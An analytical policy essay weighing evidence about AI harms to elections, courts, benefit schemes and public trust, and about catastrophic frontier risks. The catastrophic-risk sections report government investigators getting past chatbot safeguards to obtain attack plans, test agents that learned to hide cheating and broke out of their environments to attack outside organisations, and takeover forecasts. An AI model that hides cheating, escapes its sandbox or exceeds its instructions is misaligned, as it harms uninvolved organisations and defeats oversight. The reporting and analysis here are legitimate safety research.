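Suppose an agency has 100 specialists, and the shared measures occupy 60 of them. Inspecting security at frontier laboratories and checking the software that agencies use to make decisions about people would each take another 40. The joint view makes a good case for how to use the first 60, but the agency still has to choose how to use the remaining 40. It may also have to choose within a shared measure. If it receives 1,000 incident reports a year and can investigate only 50, it has to decide which harms come first.

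Tokson and colleagues accept that many particular uses of AI need their own rules, but see little reason to think that addressing one category of risk will hinder work on another. Public concern about one risk may not reduce concern about another, but the argument is less convincing when applied to specialists' time.

In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney distinguishes conflicts over values, which people have to negotiate democratically, from disagreements about which AI future is coming. For the latter, he recommends building institutions that can learn and adapt, so that mistakes remain "fixable, not permanent". Following this advice, lawmakers would pass the shared measures first and use the resulting evidence to decide how to allocate the other 40 specialists. But they would act too late if the reporting system took two years to produce useful evidence and a model capable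 of irreversible harm arrived after one.

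## What is known about AI's effects on elections, courts and public trust

Some of the evidence lawmakers would want already exists, but its quality varies. Researchers have *measured* some harms by counting cases or running experiments. They have *inferred* others from indirect signs, such as a fall in trust while AI was spreading, and the rest are only *feared*. It also matters whether a harm required a frontier model, because a law that covers only frontier models can't prevent harms done with an older chatbot or a spreadsheet.

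### What talking to a chatbot does to opinions

The best evidence is about persuasion. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

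Lin and colleagues published these results in *Nature* in December 2025. Vargiu and Nai wrote in a commentary in the same journal, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), that the American participants exchanged only three rounds of messages with the chatbot and that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger British study published in *Science* at the same time, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. It had 76,977 adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points.

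Many of those claims were inaccurate. Across the study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers asked it for facts and evidence. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. It is more likely that accuracy falls because a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of true ones.

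Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas in the British study a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. The British study was larger, so it was better able to detect such a difference.

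Building a persuasive chatbot does not require a frontier model. Hackenburg and Tappin's team took a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of its possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. A tenfold increase in training computation added only about 1.6 points. A law that applied only to frontier developers would therefore miss many people who could build a persuasive chatbot.

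### Against professional persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared frontier models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. This preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford first appeared in June 2026 and covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on British policies, relative to a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

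| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online survey panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a £1,000 prize. Forty-three of them then trained with the AI that had beaten them, but it still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It normally replied with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. AI seems to win by supplying more claims, and participants were poor at noticing when these were false.

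In another experiment, each participant could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity.

But most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The researchers measured persuasion carefully, but persuasion alone does not show harm to democracy, because someone who changes their mind after hearing accurate facts has not been harmed.

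### Why an effect in a study need not change an election

A four-point shift on a scale does not mean four extra votes per hundred people. If higher numbers mean more support for Harris, a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. Participants also received payment to finish the conversation, while voters at home can leave at any time. Even when a campaign reaches people, its rival can use the same technology on them.

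Suppose an election has a million voters and, generously, that each point on the scale is worth one vote per hundred people. A campaign's own chatbot might get 3% of voters to talk to it, while a popular assistant that consistently favoured one candidate might discuss the election with 40%. Suppose too, as in the table, that 4% of those who talk to either chatbot switch sides and a third of the effect lasts until election day. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

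| | Campaign chatbot | Popular assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who talk to it | 30,000 | 400,000 |
| Voters who switch | 1,200 | 16,000 |
| Still switched on election day | 400 | 5,333 |
| Change in the margin | 800 votes (0.08 points) | 10,667 votes (1.07 points) |

The campaign chatbot would matter only in an extremely close race, but the assistant could decide many contests, so the companies that run popular assistants are more worrying than campaigns that build their own chatbots. In the 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access. The companies with the most users are often frontier developers, so a frontier law could address this harm, but only if it covered political bias as well as dangerous capabilities.

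Nobody has shown that a popular AI assistant systematically favoured a candidate and changed votes on a large scale. A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), found that about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary. But only 1% called AI their most credible source, and a summary is much less persuasive than a nine-minute argument.

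### Fears about 2024

Before the 2024 US presidential election, experts warned that generative AI could flood voters with *deepfakes* (realistic fake recordings or images of real people) and fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). In one such deception in January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to skip the state's primary.

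That December, Kapoor and Narayanan, the computer scientists who argue for resilience, published a study of 78 election deepfakes from around the world with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They judged that half of the deepfakes involved no intent to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. Most of the deceptive content could have been made cheaply without AI, because anyone can put a false caption on an old photograph or slow down a video to make a politician sound drunk.

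This is good evidence about how people used deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about their effects, because the study did not measure votes and drew its cases from a collection compiled by journalists, which couldn't include deepfakes that nobody recognised. Individual deceptions in 2024 are documented, but the fear that deepfakes would swing a national election remains unconfirmed.

### The midterms of November 2026

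AI-generated ads became much more common in American campaigns between 2024 and 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 by May 2026. By early September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The final count was close to 300 ads and $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 spending, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

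The real growth may have been smaller than that multiple. The project found ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for signs of AI in the ads it already tracked. More press attention and more disclaimers would have made ads easier to find in 2026. But the project says it missed some ads, and a rise from about $50,000 to $187 million is too large for better detection to explain.

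Lower costs probably contributed to the use of AI in campaign ads. One ad maker said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Some ads were obvious jokes, but one showed Abdul El-Sayed, then a Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". More than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

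KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported that over 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. El-Sayed won. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign and supporters made several deepfakes of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, and Paxton lost. Strategists from both parties found the ads forgettable or absurd.

These results are weaker evidence about the ads' effects than they seem. Paxton had earlier won the Republican primary, in which an ad used AI to show his rival dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Neither his win nor his loss shows what would have happened without AI. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising usually has an effect of less than one percentage point. An effect that small would not have been visible in the results in a year when Democrats won easily. To measure it, researchers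 would have to show the ads in some randomly chosen areas and not in others.

Foreign campaigns also had little visible effect. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but these efforts appeared minimal overall, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. An Iranian operation published about 100 articles under invented names, mostly about relations with the United States. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from one another. There was no sign of hacked voting systems or altered ballot counts.

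Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories when the Brennan Center tested them between February and August. This was better than many people had feared, but most of the chatbots couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created it themselves. A voter who asked a chatbot whether the El-Sayed video was real might have received a wrong answer.

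The use of AI in the midterms has been measured, but any effect on the outcome is unknown. A person can object to a fake ad that shows a candidate celebrating a terrorist attack, whether or not it makes him lose the election. Most such ads can be made with image and video generators and don't need a frontier language model, though the newest generators may produce the most convincing fakes.

Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told NPR that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell AI ads from others, and that campaigns will target them at individuals based on their online behaviour. The first prediction is plausible because generators keep improving. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that such targeting will make much difference, although they tested conversations and written messages, not video.

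### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six nonexistent court decisions. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for his research. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since kept a public database of decisions in which a court found, or clearly implied, that someone had relied on material AI had invented. By November 2025 it listed more than 500 decisions from around the world, many involving people who were representing themselves.

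The database measures this harm, but its count is hard to interpret. The known cases are a tiny share of all court cases, since American federal courts alone receive hundreds of thousands of new ones a year. The true number must be higher than the count, because the database can include an invented citation only if somebody noticed it and a judge mentioned it. More checking would raise the count even if lawyers became no more careless.

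The court caught the mistake in each case, but opponents and judges must still spend time looking up decisions that don't exist, and a person who can't afford a lawyer may not know how to check the other side's citations. Courts can also introduce errors themselves. In October 2025, two American federal judges acknowledged that staff members had used AI to prepare rulings containing serious errors, which the judges had withdrawn. An invented precedent is worse in a ruling than in a filing because it carries the court's authority.

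A chatbot from 2023 invented cases that lawyers filed in court, so this harm does not require a frontier model. A better model may invent fewer cases, which would reduce the harm unless lawyers respond by checking less. Professional rules already make lawyers responsible for what they file, so courts have been able to fine them without an AI law.

A much larger harm to courts is still only a fear. In *AI at the Brink*, Carvão, Ancheva and Atir (2025) warn of a possible future in 2028 in which AI legal agents paralyse the courts with appeals and counterappeals. If a complaint takes a person ten hours to write and an AI ten minutes, one person could file sixty in the time that one used to take, and a judge would still have to read each of them. Counts of invented citations can't show how close this scenario is.

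### How much AI was in the benefits scandals?

The most serious documented harm comes from public agencies, though modern AI played a smaller part in it than many accounts suggest. The Dutch tax authority made the false fraud accusations that Hartzog and Silbey cite, pursuing parents over childcare benefits for more than a decade. Some parents lost their homes, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

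From 2013, the authority used a machine-learning risk model, trained on past cases, to choose which applications officials should check. Amnesty International criticised the model in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* for treating a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. The model was an early and simple form of AI compared with today's chatbots, and it led officials to suspect people who had done nothing wrong.

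Officials' decisions and the law then financially ruined parents who had come under suspicion. Under the authority's strict interpretation of the law, a parent who received €10,000 but couldn't prove that she had paid €200 of her own share might have to return the full €10,000. In the case that exposed the scandal, officials had stopped payments to hundreds of parents because they used the same childminding agency. They didn't need the model to select each family. Better software would have spared some parents an investigation but left the repayment rule in place.

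Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple averaging, not AI in this sense. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with their annual income from tax records. It divided the annual figure evenly across the year and treated any difference as a possible debt. For example, someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would have an annual income of A$26,000. Robodebt could treat that as A$1,000 every fortnight, which would wrongly suggest that the person had hidden income while unemployed.

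The Australian government used an automated scheme to unlawfully claim more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Automation let the government send far more demands than staff could have checked, and it left recipients to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

The Dutch and Robodebt harms have both been measured, in money and in people affected, and neither required a frontier model. How a statute defines AI also matters, because a law limited to systems that learn from data would cover the Dutch risk model but miss Robodebt, which hurt more people. A rule requiring an official to check the claim before an agency demands repayment would cover both without mentioning AI. That check might have helped less in the Netherlands, where officials were willing to apply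 a harsh rule by hand.

### Trust in news

Changes in public trust are the hardest of these effects to attribute to AI. The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys news audiences in dozens of countries, and it reported in 2025 that 40% of people trusted most news most of the time. That figure had not changed for three years, while hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots. In the United States, Gallup found in 2025 that 28% of adults trusted the mass media to report fully, accurately and fairly, down from around 70% in the 1970s. Most of that decline happened long before generative AI.

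In a 2020 study, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake was more likely to leave people uncertain than to fool them, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. A politician could exploit that uncertainty by calling a genuine recording fake. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that fakes let people dismiss real evidence in this way, and that slow erosion of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than changed votes.

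Surveys of worry about deepfakes don't directly measure their effects. KPBS cites a finding that 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. The figure was 66% among Republicans, whose party benefited from most of the AI ads. This could mean that deepfakes have damaged confidence in elections, or that two years of warnings have. If the warnings are responsible, alarming people about AI does some harm itself. Lasting damage to trust in news is at most inferred, and these deepfakes don't require a frontier model.

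### The sceptic's case and the problem of slow damage

A sceptic could accept all these measurements and still see little reason for an institutions-first AI law. Two American elections passed without a visible effect from AI, despite a huge increase in its use in the second. The effects of persuasion mostly fade within months. Judges already punish lawyers who cite invented cases, and trust in the media was falling long before modern chatbots existed. The worst harm came from governments that used crude software to enforce bad rules on benefits, so the sceptic would have legislators fix those rules instead of regulating AI.

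This argument is strongest on elections and weakest on public agencies. Automation let Robodebt reach more people, and more capable software could let an agency apply a bad rule to many more decisions. The sceptic is right that the remedy need not be an AI law, but the remedy would still protect institutions from software, which is much of what institutions-first advocates want.

Their main reply is that slow damage becomes obvious too late. *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy*, a 2024 essay in Just Security, compares early relief about AI with early relief about the internet. In 2004, the Pew Research Center found no support for the fear that the internet would harm democratic debate. The internet later took much of the advertising that had paid for local newspapers, and many closed. Few people had looked for harm there because most were watching how citizens argued online.

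The comparison is fair, but it relies on hindsight. People have also wrongly predicted disasters from new media, and "the damage will appear later" can excuse any lack of evidence. The reply needs some account of how large the damage might be and when it should become detectable.

A decline in trust caused by AI could take years to detect. Two surveys of 1,000 people each can differ by just over four percentage points by chance. If AI lowered trust in courts by half a point a year, two such surveys would have to be roughly nine years apart to detect the drop. Larger or more frequent surveys would reveal it sooner, but they couldn't show that AI was the cause. To show that, researchers need to compare against people or offices that AI has not affected, and these become harder to find each year.

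Even a legislator who doubts that AI harms institutions has good reason to build measurement into a law now. An agency that wants to use AI in benefit decisions could introduce it in half its offices, chosen at random, and wait a year before extending it to the rest. Comparing wrongful decisions, successful appeals and claimants' trust between the two halves would give evidence of its effects within that year. Once every office uses the software, the agency can no longer make this comparison.

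## What is known about catastrophic risk from frontier models

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers assess the risk by testing what models can do, recording the smaller harms that AI has already contributed to, and forecasting what might follow. These kinds of evidence deserve different degrees of confidence. A model that breaks into a practice network has demonstrated a capability, but it causes harm only if it attacks a real network whose defences fail.

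### Cyberattacks

Cyberattack is the easiest catastrophic risk to test, because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. One imitates a company's network, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. The institute's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 9.8 with the same computing allowance. In April the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts.

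At a 30% success rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^10). But the range had no staff watching for intruders, and on a real network one failed attempt might alert someone who then blocks the rest. The result is good evidence that the model can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended company, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same to a well-run bank.

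In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The 2025 version of the framework reserves this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had treated a model as "High", the level below, for the first time, as a precaution. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so the rating describes what the model could do without its safeguards.

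OpenAI wrote this threshold and decided that its own model, Astra, had met it. The rating puts OpenAI at a disadvantage by requiring it to restrict Astra's full abilities to a small group of testers, but it also advertises the model as powerful. A reader therefore can't tell from the rating alone whether OpenAI was being cautious or boastful.

Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. On 13 November the FBI warned that hackers around the world were using an AI-run tool to automate several stages of an intrusion, according to Actualno's *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове*, a Bulgarian news report. Their targets included banks, hospitals and energy companies, and the tool could give them privileged access to a system in under three hours. The harm described in the alert is real but not close to catastrophic.

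AI companies are also targets of cyberattacks. Kornbluh (2026) mentions a security firm's claim that its AI agents got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours (*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). The firm benefits from the publicity, and getting into business systems is different from obtaining a model's weights. But if the claim is accurate, it is a reason to doubt that AI companies could protect their weights from a determined government.

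### Biological weapons

The best experiment on biological weapons had a reassuring result, but it tested older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or only the internet while attempting laboratory tasks that stood in for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

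The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. So few people finished that a trial this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled the success rate to about 13%. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was between 69% success with AI and 55% without, which could still be due to chance.

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons.

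These findings are compatible with the trial. A state laboratory already employs people with the necessary practical skills, so better advice might solve its remaining problems, whereas a novice would still need time to learn those skills. But Anthropic was judging its own model, and nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

Kornbluh, who wants much stricter regulation, cites a Stanford biosecurity expert who told the *New York Times* that a chatbot had vividly described to him how to release a dangerous pathogen. The expert can judge such advice better than most people. He said the chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, so a novice could have received some of the same help, although an expert's questions might get better answers. The novice would still need a pathogen, and most people in the trial failed at much of the practical work. Nobody has publicly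 linked a biological attack to AI.

### A government test of chatbot safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI rely on safeguards to keep their models' most dangerous abilities from the public. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested how easily someone could get past such safeguards. It published its report on 18 November. Investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the companies' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

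MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO investigators tested four chatbots by using them to plan attacks, randomly assigning two to a mass-casualty bombing and two to an attack on the power grid. Safeguards on all four refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience, consulted experts, and judged the resulting plans "largely viable".

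Four trials can't establish how often safeguards fail. If each chatbot's safeguards had only a 50% chance of failing, all four would fail one time in 16. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test included too few trials for statistical significance. The GAO also didn't try every instruction. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, one proposed date didn't match any scheduled event, and other answers included inaccurate maps.

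A more serious weakness is that the GAO did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search. It acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, but the GAO's test can't support that claim. People also planned bombings long before chatbots existed, and a single bombing would usually not be a catastrophe in the sense frontier-first advocates mean.

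The test is better evidence about safeguards, which failed against persistent users on all four products. The companies replied that they had since improved their safeguards. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. But OpenAI ran this check itself, and repeating old requests does not show how a model would respond to an investigator who changes tactics after each refusal.

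People may already have used chatbots to plan violence. The GAO noted reports that attackers had used AI to help with an explosive device in an attack on a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 and to help plan a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, according to Actualno. Nobody knows whether they could have carried out the attacks without it. Kevin Walsh, who directs IT and cybersecurity audits at the GAO, described the problem to Cybernews as AI making it easier for people to hurt each other, rather than "AI coming for us".

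### AI agents that attacked outsiders

No user asked for the attacks in the incidents that alarmed Amodei. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents gained access to a real company's systems, but nobody has reported deaths, injuries or the failure of a vital service.

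Anthropic found similar incidents when it examined its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations since April, during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month OpenAI reported that its agents had probed US government websites, and that an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused much of its other work on its most capable models. California has since sued OpenAI, and Actualno reports more than 80 escapes from the company's test environment.

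In September the UK AI Security Institute reported on this behaviour in a simulation. It tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. The more capable model was more likely to exceed its instructions, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

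### Poor security or something worse?

Breakthrough Journal explains the Hugging Face attack without assuming any machine intent. The agents had been rewarded for undetected cheating in training, so they learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, confined them in a poorly secured test environment, and switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The article sees no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. It compares the tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft to extremes to find out when it will fail.

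The writers also call misalignment an incoherent idea, because people apply the word both to models that follow harmful instructions (for example, by helping to make a bioweapon) and to models that don't follow their instructions. People do use the word loosely, but a developer can tell these failures apart. The July attack was clearly the second kind, since the agents violated their instructions. Blaming the attack on faulty training does not make it less worrying either, because safety researchers have long expected misaligned behaviour to come from rewards that encourage the wrong thing.

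The comparison with test flights is also less reassuring than it seems, because engineers keep prototypes away from populated areas, while these agents harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part. Two leading laboratories made similar security mistakes within a few months, which suggests that at least some of the industry cannot yet run such tests safely.

The sceptics have a stronger point about scale, since frontier AI has not caused mass harm despite years of warnings. But a few years without a catastrophe can't rule out a small annual risk. If the risk were 2% a year, four years would pass without a catastrophe 92% of the time (0.98^4). Even at 10% a year, the figure would be 66%. Four such years are evidence against a current annual risk of 50%, because they would then occur only 6% of the time. They are less informative about next year's models, which may be able to do things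 that today's can't.

Lawmakers can require secure test environments without settling whether the agents had anything like intentions, since these environments would help under either explanation. The disagreement matters more for rules that slow development. If poor security is the whole problem, a company that fixes it can safely continue to build more capable models. If training also produces agents that look for ways around their limits, a more capable agent will be harder to contain, and the same fix may not work.

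### AI's part in its own development

The time developers and governments have to fix such problems depends on how quickly models improve. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

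METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate applies to tasks with clear criteria for success, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR based the estimate partly on an index of benchmark scores. In the roughly one year since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

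METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain why Anthropic's models were improving faster. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called this figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2.

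AI has not yet reached full recursive self-improvement. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

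A faster pace of progress does not show that today's models are dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The doubled pace does make fixed reporting schedules less useful, because an accurate report goes out of date sooner. If a law requires a risk report every six months, each interval now covers as much progress as a year used to.

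### How much depends on the developers

METR could make these estimates only because Anthropic let it see the data. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a legislator could still obtain the evidence confidentially, and thezvi endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

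Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, though less than a doubling. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below a factor of two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

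In this case the company's public account was more reassuring than its private one, although the August report may have been an honest attempt to summarise an uncertain number. Critics who suspect AI companies of exaggerating danger to promote their products would have expected the public account to be the more alarming one. METR also has some ties to AI companies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies give it free use of their models.

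Other evidence depends less on the developers' cooperation. The GAO used ordinary paid accounts, and outside researchers can run trials with models that anyone can buy. These methods miss unreleased models and tests inside laboratories, where this year's most alarming incidents took place. A company's own admissions can also be hard to interpret. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic's warning, in its share-sale filing, that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects to deploy such models, though it does confirm that the company considers the problem unsolved.

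### What the forecasts add

Forecasters predict much more than the tests have shown. Extrapolating from METR's findings, thezvi concludes that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and expects the result to be disastrous. The extrapolation assumes that recent growth will extend to work that AI can't yet do alone, such as the most important stages of training. Forecasts have also been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up development by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's central estimate.

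Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, sees "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. Christiano may know about unreleased models, which is a reason to take him seriously, but no published test shows that a model could take over. His warning will also be hard to check, because if "meaningful" means 5%, there would probably be no takeover even if he is right.

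## How experts and the public rank the harms

A lawmaker can't check one insider's warning but could ask whether other experts share it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, and may then change their answers.

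### How the panel worked

To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The researchers found some candidates through a database of authors and conference attendees, and others through colleagues, professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. About 45% of the panel worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies.

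The experts answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 163 could rate AI's lack of transparency but only 34 its environmental harm.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. *Catastrophic harm* meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage of similar scale to things like rights and democracy. This definition is broader than the usual one in the frontier debate. It includes the cyberattack Amodei fears, which would be costly enough to qualify, but also a worldwide collapse of democracy in which nobody died.

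The experts estimated these chances for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, governments and organisations would continue their existing practices without adding safeguards specific to AI. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately did not say which efforts.

### What the experts ranked highest

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

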